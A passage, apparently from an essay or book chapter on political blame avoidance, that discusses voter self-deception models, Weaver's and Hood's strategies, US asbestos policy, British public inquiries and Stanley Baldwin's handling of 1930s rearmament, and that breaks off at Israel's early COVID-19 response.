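Such an outcome is always possible in Denter's model, but sometimes a better one is too. The better outcome is possible only if people would be no worse off facing a severe threat that the government handles properly than facing a mild one that it acts against unnecessarily. A voter who expects the government to act anyway may then prefer to believe that the measures are necessary. Voters who trust the government in this way accept alarming information, and candidates who expect them to do so can propose the right policy.

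The trust in government required can be very high. Suppose that unnecessary action lowers welfare by 1 unit, while a severe threat lowers it by 0.5 units with proper action and 9.5 without it. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of a severe threat exceeds 10 per cent, the same threshold as for the dam above the small town. But a voter finds it more comforting to believe that the threat is severe only if they are more than 95 per cent sure that the government will act.

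If severe climate change would do great harm even after the best response, the better outcome is no longer possible. Denter infers that describing the consequences as catastrophic can backfire, because it gives voters more reason to dismiss the evidence. An official who wants support for a precaution might do better to stress how much of the loss it would prevent.

In the basic model, voters lose nothing by deceiving themselves, and candidates face no later election in which voters could punish them for a disaster. The model also assumes that voters want reassurance. Candidates have little to gain by offering less protection to people who are already frightened and demand it, as residents below a leaking dam might. Denter reports finding patterns consistent with the model's predictions in a first look at the data, though these could have other causes.

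## How officeholders avoid blame by limiting the agenda, passing responsibility and delaying

In formal models, officials usually either act or wait. Real officials can also use agenda limitation, buck-passing and delay to influence what voters find out and whom they hold responsible. These tactics make it harder for critics to say later that the minister decided to do nothing, even though they don't make the dam any safer.

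Weaver listed eight strategies for avoiding blame. The political scientist Christopher Hood later sorted blame avoidance strategies into three groups. Presentational strategies change what people hear about a problem, through excuses, arguments or the timing of news. Agency strategies change who is formally responsible for it. Policy strategies change what the government does, favoring the choices or procedures that are easiest to defend. The table applies Weaver's list to the dam and matches each strategy to the closest of Hood's groups.

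| Weaver's strategy | What the minister might do | Hood's group |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agenda | Keep the gauge report away from the cabinet | Policy |
| Redefine the issue | Describe the problem as one of faulty gauges | Presentational |
| Throw good money after bad | Keep paying for patches so that nobody loses water yet | Policy |
| Pass the buck | Refer the report to a regional water authority | Agency |
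| Find a scapegoat | Blame the previous government for the dam's design | Presentational |
| Jump on the bandwagon | Support reinforcement once everyone else does | Policy |
| Spread the blame | Have all the parties sign the decision | Agency |
| Limit one's own discretion | Adopt a rule that fixes when a dam needs work | Policy |

Several strategies could fit in more than one group. Delay is not listed separately, but it often combines all three. A minister who appoints a review commission postpones the decision, hands the question to outsiders and can answer critics by saying the commission is at work.

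The history of asbestos in the United States includes many of these strategies. Manufacturers valued asbestos, a fibrous mineral, because it resists fire. Breathing its dust can cause asbestosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs, and several cancers, usually 20 to 40 years later. In *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, the economist Charlotte Twight traced what federal officials knew about these dangers and how they responded.

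### Keeping a warning from becoming a decision

Limiting the agenda reduces the blame officials face because nobody can accuse them of rejecting a proposal that never came up. The simplest way to do this is not to look for hazards, since an agency that tests for one and finds it must either act or explain why it has not. An agency that already has the information can get much the same protection by not passing it on.

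In 1932 the US Bureau of Mines told a company that asbestos dust was "one of the most dangerous dusts to which man is exposed". The Bureau also published a yearbook that summarized literature relevant to the asbestos industry. Twight found that the summaries from 1935 to 1963 did not mention a single article on the mineral's dangers to health. The word "asbestosis" first appeared in the yearbook in 1964.

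In 1941 the head of the Navy's preventive medicine division wrote that he was certain the Navy was not protecting its shipyard workers as it should. About 4.5 million people worked around asbestos in government and contract shipyards during the Second World War, and nobody warned them of the hazard. The Navy adopted an exposure limit in 1943 but did not enforce it. In the 1960s it tested the lungs of some workers and kept the results from them, even when X-rays showed signs of disease in most of those examined. It first required warning signs in 1973.

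Information about asbestos safety stayed in agencies and the committees that oversaw them, which had reasons to keep quiet, so most members of Congress never had to take a position on it. In 1963 the government was still paying up to half the cost of some asbestos exploration, and between 1967 and 1977 Congress approved the sale of nearly 76,000 tons of asbestos from the national stockpile.

This conduct did serious harm. A shipyard worker who had seen his own X-ray could have changed jobs or gone to a doctor. Because the diseases took decades to appear, waiting for people exposed during the war to fall ill meant waiting until about 1970, when a stricter limit could no longer help them.

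It is less clear that fear of blame was the reason. Twight classes the period from 1945 to 1969 as concealed credit claiming, in which officeholders quietly earned the gratitude of asbestos producers and hid the costs from everyone else. Hiding the costs also delayed the blame, but the agencies had other motives. The Navy was fighting a war, and the Bureau of Mines existed partly to serve mining. Officials were also not simply waiting for certainty. The danger to people who worked with the raw fibre was well known in the 1930s, although experts disagreed about the risk to those who handled asbestos insulation until a scientific conference in 1964.

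Keeping matters off the agenda can also be reasonable. A cabinet cannot discuss every odd gauge reading, so somebody has to decide which warnings deserve its time. Engineers who forward only the most serious readings limit the agenda, and so does a minister who hides an embarrassing one. An outsider who sees only a short agenda cannot tell which has happened.

### Passing the decision to someone else

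By about 1970, Congress could no longer keep the dangers of asbestos obscure. Workers from the wartime shipyards were falling ill and suing manufacturers, and newspapers and broadcasters covered their cases. By 1978, half of Americans knew that asbestos could damage their health. Twight dates the start of blame avoidance in Congress to this period, some thirty years after many people in the federal government had learned of the danger. On this dating, blame avoidance began when the public recognised the harm, whereas Weaver's theory would lead us to expect it when officeholders did. This suggests that officials may feel little pressure from a warning that only they have read.

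Congress responded by giving new powers to federal agencies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) would set limits for workplaces, the Consumer Product Safety Commission would deal with household goods, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would regulate air pollution and, later, asbestos in schools. This kind of buck-passing lowers the blame on legislators whichever way the agency decides, because they can side with industry if the agency is too strict and with the victims if it is too lax.

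In 1977 the commission received a report it had ordered, which found that about 100 consumer products, including hand-held hairdryers, contained asbestos. It decided not to pursue the matter. A television station then had hairdryers tested and found asbestos in one in five. Some gave off fibres at levels similar to those officials considered hazardous in schools. The station gave its results to the commission on 24 March 1979 and broadcast them four days later. Members of Congress acted only after the broadcast, summoning the commission's chairman to a hearing and publicly criticising the agency.

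A subtler advantage of delegation is that an agency's workplace limits can sound very small while allowing workers to inhale millions of asbestos fibres. OSHA allowed 12 fibres per cubic centimetre of air in 1971, 5 in 1972, 2 in 1976 and 0.2 in 1986. A worker breathes 6 to 10 million cubic centimetres of air in an eight-hour shift, so the 1972 limit allowed 30 to 50 million fibres a shift. The agency did not count fibres of 5 microns or shorter, which can also cause disease. Until 1986 its limits aimed to prevent only asbestosis, although much lower exposures can cause cancer.

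Twight argues that this suited Congress because the rules looked strict and only specialists could see the gaps. If the public noticed them, Congress could blame the agency. But the agency had defensible reasons for some of its choices, such as the lower cost of the microscopes it told employers to use. The limit also fell sixtyfold in fifteen years, which protected workers whatever the motive.

In 1986 Congress ordered the EPA to write rules for asbestos in schools. The agency set up a committee of interested organisations and promised to propose any rules they agreed on. If the rules caused trouble, Congress could blame the EPA, and the EPA could blame the committee. Negotiating may also have produced an early compromise and saved administrative costs, so it is hard to know how much the chance to share blame mattered.

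Congress has also left much of asbestos policy to the courts. USC Dornsife's *What Lies Beneath the Asbestos Crisis* reports the political scientist Jeb Barnes's view that courts and agencies kept making policy, often out of public view, while Congress was deadlocked. Barnes attributes part of the deadlock to the lawsuits, which created a complicated mix of winners and losers who could not unite behind reform. A legislature may therefore leave a problem to judges because its members cannot agree on a solution, whether or not they fear blame.

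Passing responsibility does most harm when the recipient lacks the power or money to solve the problem. In 1980 Congress created a programme of grants and loans to find and remove asbestos in schools, and assigned it to the Department of Education. The White House budget office rejected the department's request for money, and the programme never received any. Members of Congress later attacked the EPA over its weak rules on asbestos in schools. One of them, Norman Lent, admitted that it was popular in an election year to "heap all kinds of abuse on EPA".

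The harm can last if the arrangement protects officials from blame too well. In a study of political arguments over blame, Hinterleitner (2022) found that governments have little incentive to deal with a controversial issue when institutions spread the blame for it widely.

Yet most legislators cannot judge how to count fibres under a microscope, and they would probably set worse limits than a specialist agency. Delegation can also protect a decision from party politics. To delegate honestly, legislators would have to give the agency enough money and authority to do the job, which Congress did not do for schools in 1980.

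Federal policy eventually became stricter despite the fear of blame. In 1989, the EPA announced a phased ban on most asbestos products, thirteen years after Congress gave it the power to do so, though a federal court threw out most of the ban in 1991. Critics called the ban and the school rules too costly for the lives they would save. Twight concluded that officeholders' incentives encourage regulation that is "first late, then inadequate, and finally perhaps excessive". The asbestos industry and the White House also influenced the outcome. For example, budget officials met Canadian officials off the record and advised them on how to oppose the ban. The case fits the theory of blame avoidance, but industry influence could also explain much of the delay.

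### Delay by review and inquiry

An official can also postpone a decision by starting a consultation, research programme or expert review that has to finish first. As with the minister's two-year study of the gauges, public attention can move on in the meantime, and critics have no refusal to quote.

The public bears the risk during a delay. If the dam has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing over the next ten years, spread evenly, there is a 1 per cent chance that it will collapse during a two-year review. If a collapse would cause a loss of 50 billion dollars, the expected loss during the review is 500 million dollars. The review might be worth this if it could change the minister's decision, but not if it only confirms what the engineers have already reported.

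Most of the research on delay concerns British public inquiries. These are temporary, independent bodies that ministers appoint to investigate a disaster or scandal and recommend how to prevent another. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 57 books and articles on inquiries in Britain and similar countries, and found that researchers often describe an inquiry as a way for a government to delay action while seeming to act. Inquiries usually take several years and sometimes more than a decade. By the time one reports, other people may have dealt with the problem or forgotten it. In September 2025, the United Kingdom had 24 inquiries under way or announced.

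Appointing an inquiry may calm a minister's critics for now, but its chair may eventually blame the minister. In *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010) studied how British governments decided whether to appoint inquiries between 1984 and 2003, under Margaret Thatcher, John Major and Tony Blair. A search of national newspapers found 620 public issues that did not lead to an inquiry. Inquiries made up 6.6 per cent of all the cases, which implies about 44 inquiries.

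Sulitzeanu-Kenan compared the issues that led to inquiries with a random sample of those that did not. Coders recorded who was blamed, and treated blame on private individuals, companies or local authorities as remote from the government. The analysis also accounted for press coverage, the government's popularity, election timing, the number of casualties and whether ministers had already refused an inquiry into the same matter.

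Short-term blame avoidance, press coverage and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the decision. The influence of popularity is strong evidence of a political motive, because a government that wanted only to learn from a disaster would have no reason to consider its standing in the polls. Press coverage is weaker evidence, since there may also be more to learn from a heavily covered disaster.

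Under the UK's Inquiries Act 2005, a minister may set up an inquiry into events that have caused public concern but does not have to. No British government has held a public inquiry into the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, although campaigners called for one. Thomas and Cooper (2020), in *Understanding issue salience, social inequality and the (non) appointment of UK public inquiries*, suggest that an issue attracts the attention needed for an inquiry when the public can relate to the victims, the failings are visible and somebody seems to deserve blame. A slow hazard with scattered victims, as asbestos was for decades, would meet none of these conditions well.

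Officeholders can therefore avoid blame by appointing an inquiry or by refusing one. The victims of a disaster are often the people who most want an inquiry. British health service patients contracted HIV and hepatitis from infected blood products, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, and waited decades for an inquiry. When one opened in 2018, one of the victims, Chris Smith, said that there had "been no blame in any way" and called for some sort of accountability, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Public inquiries* (2026).

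The modern inquiry also began as a way to make ministers more accountable. Critch (2023), in *Britain's 'favoured response' to crises*, traces it to the Marconi scandal early in the twentieth century, when a parliamentary committee investigated allegations of corruption in the government and split on party lines. The committee's failure created demand for investigators independent of Parliament. According to Critch, most scholars see inquiries as either a means of accountability or a tool of the state. Critch finds neither view convincing, because the first overlooks how much governments want to protect themselves and the second exaggerates how far they can control the outcome.

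Governments keep some control over an inquiry because they can limit what it investigates and ignore what it recommends. Goodwin and colleagues describe research showing that inquiries are good at making officials explain themselves but have no power to enforce changes. Some inquiries still lead to reform. After Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, was convicted of murdering 15 of his patients, an inquiry led to changes in cremation rules, checks on doctors and access to drugs.

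All these inquiries took place after something had gone wrong. A minister who orders a review of an uncertain warning faces a different choice, because there are no victims yet to demand answers. The findings show that fear of blame can influence when governments investigate, but they are only indirect evidence that it leads officials to study a threat instead of acting on it.

### Whether avoiding blame works

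Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007), in *Scything the grass*, used press coverage of 40 events between 1984 and 2003 to test a claim British critics often make, that an inquiry kicks a problem into the long grass, where people lose interest in it. Coverage faded no differently after a government appointed an inquiry than it did for events without one. An inquiry can even revive interest, because its public hearings may become the day's main news.

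Ministers might still benefit if an inquiry changed whom people held responsible. *If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) used web experiments with 474 British citizens to test whether appointing an inquiry affects how much responsibility people assign to the politician who appoints it. It also tested the claim that people find an inquiry's report more credible than other verdicts, which would make a favourable report especially valuable. The findings did not support either claim.

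Delegation has a somewhat better record of reducing blame. In an experiment published in 2016, Oliver James and colleagues asked 1,000 people in England how much they blamed local politicians for badly maintained streets. People who read that politicians managed the work themselves blamed them more than people who read nothing about who managed it, and more than people who read that a unit inside the council did. Contracting the work to a private firm did not reduce blame in this way. Poor street maintenance is a minor failure, though, and people may be less willing to excuse a minister for a collapsed dam.

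Openly denying responsibility seems to work worst. In experiments using both invented and real situations, Miller and Reeves found that executives keep more support if they accept responsibility after a crisis. The executives differed only in how they explained their part in the failure, so the experiments compared two of what Hood calls presentational strategies. They therefore provide little evidence about delegating a decision years earlier or keeping it off the agenda.

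Everyone in such an experiment reads about the executive and the crisis together, but voters outside an experiment may never connect the two. This difference may explain why officials deflect blame even though voters dislike it. Suppose that a minister would lose 6 points of support by accepting blame, and 10 points by denying it if voters held the minister responsible anyway. If there is an even chance that voters will never link the minister to the failure, the minister would lose only 5 points on average by denying blame, and so does better not to accept it.

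Accepting responsibility can also do harm that an opinion survey does not measure. A minister who admits a mistake may have to resign, or may give victims grounds to sue. In 1982 a senior official at the US Justice Department told Congress that the government had no duty under tort law to pay damages to the victims of asbestos disease. An official who publicly accepted blame for the wartime shipyards might have impressed voters, but would have undermined that defence in court while sick workers were suing.

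Officials may also misjudge what works. They hear from angry critics more often than from voters who quietly respect an honest admission, and because they spend their careers avoiding scandals, they have little chance to find out how the public would have responded.

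## British rearmament and electoral fear in the 1930s

Stanley Baldwin, who became British prime minister for the third time in June 1935, is the politician critics most often accuse of risking his country's safety to win an election. In November 1936 he told the House of Commons that he would certainly have lost an election if he had asked voters to support rearmament against Germany. Winston Churchill and many later writers treated this as a confession. But Baldwin was talking about an earlier period than they claimed, and Britain had already begun to rearm by the 1935 election. Historians can now compare his explanation with what ministers wrote in government papers at the time.

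### How fast Britain rearmed

From 1919, British governments planned their armed forces assuming there would be no major war for at least ten years. The Cabinet abandoned this Ten Year Rule in March 1932, after Japan attacked Manchuria and Shanghai. Hitler took power in Germany the following January. In November 1933 the service chiefs and officials from the Treasury and Foreign Office, meeting as the Defence Requirements Committee, began to list the worst gaps in Britain's defences.

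The Defence Requirements Committee's report of February 1934 identified Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy" and recommended rebuilding all three services, according to International School History's *The Ten Year Rule*. It also called for a small army that could fight on the Continent. Neville Chamberlain, who controlled spending as chancellor of the exchequer, wanted to deter Germany rather than fight it. The Cabinet cut the army's share from about £40 million over five years to about £20 million, but gave the air force more squadrons than the committee had requested. The committee had wanted to complete an old plan for 52 squadrons at home, and the expansion Baldwin announced in July 1934 would provide 75 within five years.

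In March 1935 a white paper, or statement of government policy, made the case for general rearmament, but ministers were still mostly filling gaps in plans from the 1920s. *Grand Strategy*, an official history by Gibbs, dates the shift to general rearmament to late July 1935, when ministers asked the committee what each service would need by March 1939. The committee's answer reached them in November, the month of a general election, and the Cabinet adopted it early in 1936. The new air programme, Scheme F, provided for more than 8,000 aircraft in three years, compared with 3,800 in two years under the previous programme. In 1937 the government launched a five-year rearmament loan of £400 million.

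Postan (1952), in *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, part of the official history of war production, estimates annual spending on equipment and stores. The table gives the figures in millions of pounds. From 1937 the totals include government arms factories.

| Year ending March | Army | Navy | Air force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 6.9 | 20.9 | 9.4 | 37.2 |
| 1935 | 8.5 | 24.2 | 9.9 | 42.6 |
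| 1936 | 12.5 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 60.7 |
| 1937 | 21.4 | 42.0 | 39.3 | 104.2 |
| 1938 | 44.3 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 182.2 |
| 1939 | 67.6 | 82.9 | 109.9 | 273.1 |

Spending rose by 42 per cent in the year to March 1936, and more than half of that year had passed before the election. It rose by more than 70 per cent in each of the next two years. Britain was therefore rearming before Baldwin asked the voters for permission, though from a very low level.

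### The East Fulham by-election

Baldwin later traced his fears to a by-election in East Fulham, a London constituency, on 25 October 1933. The Evening Post's *Labour Victory* (1933) reported John Wilmot had won the seat for Labour by 17,790 votes to 12,950. In the 1931 general election, the Conservative had beaten Labour there by 23,438 votes to 8,917. Wilmot said the British people wanted no more war and expected their government to lead the world in disarming. Germany had walked out of the disarmament conference in Geneva eleven days before the vote.

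The Liberal newspaper the News Chronicle took both sides of the argument historians would later have. It said that the main issue had been peace and how to ensure it, but also that East Fulham had voted for "better houses, not bigger battleships".

Baldwin and the Conservative Central Office believed that pacifism had decided the result. *Pacifism and Politics in Britain* (1980) disputes that the winner, Wilmot, was a pacifist. It says he supported collective security, in which members of the League of Nations would act together against an aggressor. Some of the confusion came from the word "pacifism", which people used ambiguously at the time, according to the historian Martin Ceadel, cited in *British Rearmament in the 1930s* (1975). It could mean refusing to fight any war, or wanting countries to work together to prevent one. People who voted for Wilmot to keep the peace were therefore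 not necessarily voting against weapons.

Labour was also gaining ground where peace was not the obvious issue. It won Wakefield in April 1932, and *The beginning of a flowing tide for Labour* (Society for the Study of Labour History, 2022) suggests that the Labour candidate's record on housing may have helped. In January 1933 the Conservatives held a seat in Liverpool, but their majority fell from 13,144 to 2,786. The Spectator (1933) attributed Labour's larger vote there to anger over unemployment and the means test, which determined who could receive benefits.

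East Fulham was a less secure seat than it looked, because Labour had done disastrously everywhere in 1931. The Conservatives had won the seat by only about five percentage points in 1929. Alexander (1986) adds, in a letter to the Spectator, that the Conservative candidate in 1933 was a controversial landlord.

Baldwin's biographers Keith Middlemas and John Barnes nevertheless argued that the by-elections of these years justified his fears. C. T. Stannage attacked their account in a 1971 article on East Fulham, and the historian Henry Pelling agreed that it was misleading.

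The vote totals are consistent with the peace issue having had some effect in East Fulham. In Liverpool the Conservatives lost nearly 9,000 votes while Labour gained only 1,500, so most of the missing voters probably stayed at home. In East Fulham Labour gained almost 8,900, so voters there turned to Labour as well as deserting the government. A war scare and bad housing could both have contributed, but nobody polled the voters, so the effect of each can't be measured.

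Baldwin would still have had a reason to delay rearmament if he mistook a protest about housing for a vote against arms. But the government's conduct over the next few months does not suggest that the result frightened it into silence.

### What ministers wrote in 1934

In November 1933, within weeks of the by-election, the government announced that Britain could not remain inferior in the air and must have full parity. The following February, the air secretary, Lord Londonderry, sent the Cabinet his plans for the year in a memorandum reproduced in The National Archives' *Slowness of rearmament*. He proposed creating two new squadrons for home defence and properly forming two others that existed only on paper.

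Londonderry was "gravely perturbed" that other countries were expanding their air forces much faster. He reminded his colleagues that 74 per cent of London and provincial newspapers had endorsed the demand for parity. He expected his small programme to "arouse considerable criticism" outside pacifist circles. He recommended it anyway, because the disarmament talks were unresolved and it took years to train people, buy land and build aerodromes.

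Less than four months after East Fulham, Londonderry, the minister responsible for the air force, was expecting blame for doing too little. Ministers might not put their worst electoral fears in a Cabinet paper, but he would have had little reason to mention press support if he thought public opinion made a larger programme impossible.

Other ministers saw support for rearmament. In October 1934, according to the newspaper report *British Arms Policy*, Chamberlain publicly defended higher spending on air defence and pointed out that the Conservative conference had promised to back whatever expenditure safety required. In May 1935 Baldwin discussed a spending project, apparently for armaments, with the editor of The Times. He expected it to be "highly popular" and to provide a great deal of work the following winter. *British Rearmament in the 1930s* calls this over-optimistic, but it suggests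 Baldwin believed voters could accept more arms.

### The election of 1935

Between late 1934 and June 1935, supporters of the League of Nations organised the Peace Ballot, an unofficial national survey that about 11.6 million people answered. More than 10 million favoured reducing armaments by international agreement, but 6.8 million also supported using military force, if necessary, to stop one country from attacking another, and 2.4 million opposed it. A government that presented rearmament as support for the League could therefore hope to win over many people who hated arms races.

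Baldwin took this approach when he called an election for November. He opened the campaign by declaring that he would not stay in office without the power to strengthen all the armed forces (Williamson, 2004, *Baldwin's Reputation*). Chamberlain wanted to make rearmament the dominant issue, but Baldwin presented it as a way to meet Britain's international obligations.

The manifesto called the condition of the defence forces "not satisfactory" and promised to repair the gaps, but said the programme would be strictly limited to what safety and the League required. Baldwin also promised voters "no great armaments", a pledge Langworth (2011) discusses in *Churchill's Consistency*.

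Giles (1976), in *An Analysis of the Parliamentary Opposition to the National Government's Handling*, concludes that the government avoided drawing attention to rearmament unless it could connect the policy with the League. Both sides campaigned heavily on domestic matters. Voters could still learn about the plans from Labour's manifesto, which accused Baldwin of wanting a "vast and expensive rearmament". The government won about 430 of the 615 seats.

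Whether this gave Baldwin a mandate to rearm depends on the definition. *British Rearmament in the 1930s* takes a mandate to mean only that a party has put an issue before the electorate, and in that sense he had one. But spending on equipment tripled over the next two years, which few voters would have expected from a promise of no great armaments. Stannage charged Baldwin with deceiving the country about the need to rearm, which the 1975 article considers too simple. Voters knew that he wanted more arms, but he encouraged them to expect a modest programme. There is clearer evidence of electoral fear in how he described rearmament than in how willing he was to pursue it.

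### What Baldwin told the Commons

On 12 November 1936 Churchill, then a Conservative backbencher, accused the government of drifting while Germany armed. Baldwin's reply appears in full in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

Baldwin began with the defence cuts of 1924 to 1929, and reminded MPs that the whole government had agreed to them, including Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer. Defence spending fell from £119.8 million in 1925–26 to £115.7 million the next year (Hansard, 1934). Baldwin said that he and Churchill differed over the years from 1933 onwards, and that he would give his own views "with an appalling frankness".

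Baldwin recalled that the disarmament conference had still been sitting and that pacifist feeling had probably been stronger than at any time since the war. He said the government had lost East Fulham by about 7,000 votes (the actual margin was 4,840) "on no issue but the pacifist". He asked whether anyone believed that voters would have rallied to a call for rearmament "at that moment", and said he could imagine no surer way to lose an election.

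A few sentences earlier, Baldwin had told MPs, "I am speaking of 1933 and 1934." He said that events in the winter of 1934–35 had then shown people the danger, and that the government had won a mandate nobody would have believed possible a year before.

The election Baldwin said he would have lost never took place. The government had won an enormous majority in 1931 and did not have to face the voters again until 1936. Churchill argued that ministers' responsibility for public safety "requires no mandate". Baldwin replied that arming without one would have defeated his purpose. He presumably feared that a backlash would bring in a government less willing to rearm.

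Churchill called Baldwin's speech a "squalid confession" in a letter the next day. In a 1938 collection of speeches, he printed a shortened version that ended before Baldwin mentioned the mandate of 1935. According to Williamson, Churchill also cut about 230 words from his own speech in the debate, including an acknowledgement that Baldwin had "fought, and largely won" that election on rearmament. In his 1948 memoirs, he wrote that Baldwin had admitted neglecting national safety "because he was afraid of losing the election". The book's index, which his publishers prepared, listed Baldwin as confessing to putting party before country.

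Reginald Bassett, who taught politics at the London School of Economics, went back to the full text of Baldwin's speech that year. The Spectator's *A Spectator's Notebook* (1948) summarised his argument that "at that moment" could not refer to the 1935 election, because Baldwin had just said he meant 1933 and 1934. Williamson accepts this but corrects Bassett's belief that ministers had decided in those years to postpone both rearmament and an election. Baldwin was only imagining what would have happened.

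Bassett's correction removes the supposed confession of fraud in 1935, but Baldwin did give the likely reaction of voters as his reason for not doing more in 1933 and 1934. Langworth, who writes about Churchill and largely accepts the correction, still concludes that Baldwin was more reluctant than Churchill to risk votes.

Baldwin's 1936 speech is weak evidence of what he had thought three years earlier. By 1936 his critics were blaming him for rearming late, and it was convenient for him to say that the public would not have let him start sooner. His Cabinet colleagues were bewildered because they thought he had made their record on rearmament sound worse than it was, and he later called the passage stupid.

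Even Churchill conceded in 1948 that Baldwin had feared a Labour government would do less to rearm, and had not been clinging to office. The fear was reasonable, since Labour opposed all rearmament until October 1935. A minister who cared only about defence might also have avoided an early election on rearmament. But that would not explain why Baldwin did not order more weapons without an election.

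### Money, industry and the hope of peace

The government won a fresh majority in November 1935 and could wait up to five years before the next election. Spending on rearmament then grew faster, but the Cabinet went on limiting it for financial and industrial reasons. If fear of losing an election had been the main obstacle, ministers should have given the armed services most of what they wanted once the election was over.

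In 1936 ministers allowed Scheme F an extra six months to avoid disrupting industry. In the autumn of 1937 the minister for co-ordinating defence reminded the service chiefs that rearmament must not interfere with normal trade. At the end of that year the Air Ministry estimated that its minimum programme would cost £650 million or more by 1941, but the spending planned in March 1938 was only about £500 million.

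The Treasury's case for limiting rearmament spending was partly strategic. In 1938 the chancellor argued that Britain could not match an aggressor in a short war, so its hopes of victory depended on being able to pay for a long one. Chamberlain had worried about the cost since 1934, when he called the prospect of spending £85 million on rearmament over five years "staggering". Officials also believed that heavy government spending had worsened the economic crisis of the early 1930s.

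These worries were partly political, because voters would notice higher taxes or poorer social services. But the government raised income tax several times to pay for arms, which a party governed mainly by electoral fear would have tried to avoid. Chamberlain did most to limit spending before the 1935 election, but he was also the minister who wanted to fight that election openly on rearmament, so his caution about money can hardly have come from a belief that voters would reject more arms.

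The industrial argument was weaker in the early years. Postan found that officials never measured how much rearmament would disrupt the economy and did not account for the many idle workers and factories. *British Rearmament in the 1930s* cites research showing that there was enough spare capacity to avoid shortages until 1937. Ministers were choosing to protect ordinary business. By early 1938, however, aircraft orders had reached the limit of what the industry could make. When Scheme F ended that spring, the air force had received about 4,500 of the 8,000 aircraft, including some 3,000 ordered under earlier programmes.

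Some of the delay was sensible given what officials knew at the time. In February 1934 they knew of only 234 German military aircraft and another 65 under construction. The air staff did not want to fill its squadrons with aircraft that would soon be obsolete, since much faster all-metal models such as the Spitfire were still in development. Ministers also had good reason to try for a disarmament agreement first. But they were slow to recognise how quickly Germany was building aircraft, and in May 1935 Baldwin admitted he had been wrong about its future production.

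Public opinion influenced the kind of air force Britain bought. Postan writes that until 1936 the plans aimed for an impressive-looking front line, with too few reserves for a long war. They were meant partly to reassure the public that Baldwin was keeping his promises and partly to impress the Germans and Italians. Voters could read about new squadrons in the newspapers but would probably never hear about spare engines. Here the wish to satisfy the public encouraged rearmament, though not of the most useful kind.

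Gibbs explains the slow start more simply, by arguing that ministers felt much as the public did. Both had been horrified by the First World War and wanted to believe that another could not happen. Ministers who shared the public's hopes could have followed public opinion without fearing it. Gibbs concludes that Baldwin and Chamberlain "swam with a very strong tide", with substantial support from the military chiefs.

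The case therefore supports a weaker claim than the usual one. Fear of voters probably made Baldwin tie rearmament to the League, play down its scale and leave the largest decisions until after the election. It did not make him refuse to rearm, and concern about money and hopes for peace slowed him at least as much.

### The blame that came after Dunkirk

While in office, Baldwin complained in Glasgow, shortly after his speech to the Commons, that some people blamed the government for rearming at all and others for not starting two years sooner. The New Zealand Herald's *Mr. Baldwin's Speech* (1936) reported that he had "nothing to retract". Neither criticism cost him his post. He retired in May 1937 as the most respected figure in British public life, by Williamson's account, and publishers competed for his memoirs.

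Baldwin's reputation collapsed in the summer of 1940. After the German army had driven British forces out of France at Dunkirk, three journalists writing as "Cato" published *Guilty Men*, an attack on the politicians of the 1930s. Its early printings placed the East Fulham by-election in 1935 instead of 1933, which made Baldwin's remark about losing an election seem to refer to that year's general election, which he had won. Strangers sent him abusive letters. When the authorities took the gates of his house for scrap metal, a Conservative MP who had strongly supported his case for rearmament in 1935 told the Commons that Baldwin needed them as protection from "the just indignation of the mob".

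Historians can reasonably argue that Britain rearmed too slowly. But Baldwin's critics increasingly said he had failed to rearm at all, and they blamed him for decisions many people had shared. Some of Chamberlain's followers claimed that Baldwin's refusal to rearm had forced Chamberlain to appease Hitler, although Chamberlain had set the limits on arms spending in 1934 and 1935.

Politicians who had opposed rearmament received much less blame. Michael Foot, who co-wrote *Guilty Men*, had stood for Labour in 1935 and attacked Baldwin for seeking a mandate to rearm. During the war, the Labour minister Ernest Bevin told Baldwin that he was angry to see him blamed for "a national failure". But in April 1945, with an election approaching, Bevin said publicly that Baldwin had won the 1935 election on a lie.

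The way Baldwin was treated counts against the idea that inaction carries little political risk. He had taken some action, and he had excuses that ought to protect an official who waits, including unclear evidence, divided opinion and widely shared responsibility. None of this helped him much after a military disaster, when people wanted someone to blame and could quote what looked like a confession. His attempt at frankness gave his critics their best evidence, although accepting responsibility helped the executives in Miller and Reeves's experiments.

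The blame came too late to affect his career, about six years after the period he had described and three years after he retired. In purely electoral terms his approach succeeded, because he won in 1935 and left office when he chose. A politician who also cared about his reputation in old age would have had more reason to rearm sooner.

Later politicians may not have learned from Baldwin's example to act sooner. They could equally have concluded that it was safer to oppose a precaution and change sides later, or never to mention elections when explaining a delay. Historians did not begin to assess him more evenly until the 1960s, more than a decade after his death in 1947.

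## When fear of blame produces too much action

Baldwin had already retired when critics turned on him for doing too little. A politician who expected such blame while still in office would have a motive to do too much. Flynn feared this kind of overreaction to H1N1, and some incumbents in Fishman and Klunover's model act too readily. If fear of blame can explain panicked precautions as well as delayed ones, this seriously challenges the claim that it makes officials wait.

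### Deliberate underreaction and overreaction

Officials can respond out of proportion to a threat deliberately, as well as by misjudging it. *Blame Avoidance, Crisis Exploitation, and COVID-19 Governance Response in Israel* (Maor, 2021) describes how a government may underreact to spare a group whose support it needs, or overreact to protect itself from the charge of having done too little. Maor considers that charge especially damaging in a crisis because it suggests that a leader failed in the basic duty to protect life, perhaps to please a special interest.

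Maor takes this idea from research by Gilad and colleagues on how regulators answer their critics. Regulators accused of being too lenient tended to admit a problem and blame someone else for it. Those accused of being too strict tended to deny that the harm was significant and defend their rules. This suggests they found strictness easier to defend than leniency, although the research shows only how they replied to criticism, not how they had made their decisions.

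Doing too little to avoid blame can later lead to doing too much. Suppose the minister ignores the drifting gauges to avoid blame from the farmers, and a newspaper then obtains the engineers' report. Moderate repairs might still be enough, but they would look like more neglect. To avoid blame from the city, the minister may instead empty the reservoir and evacuate the valley.

A leader who depends less on voters or coalition partners has less reason to do either. Maor expects leaders to be most drawn to extreme measures when both the danger and their hold on office are uncertain.

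### Israel's first COVID-19 shutdown

By early March 2020, three elections in about a year had failed to produce a stable government in Israel. Benjamin Netanyahu was leading a caretaker administration and was due in court on 17 March on charges of fraud, bribery and breach of trust. On 5 March, a week after Israel confirmed its first case of COVID-19, a newspaper quoted him as saying he had told health officials "to overreact rather than underreact".

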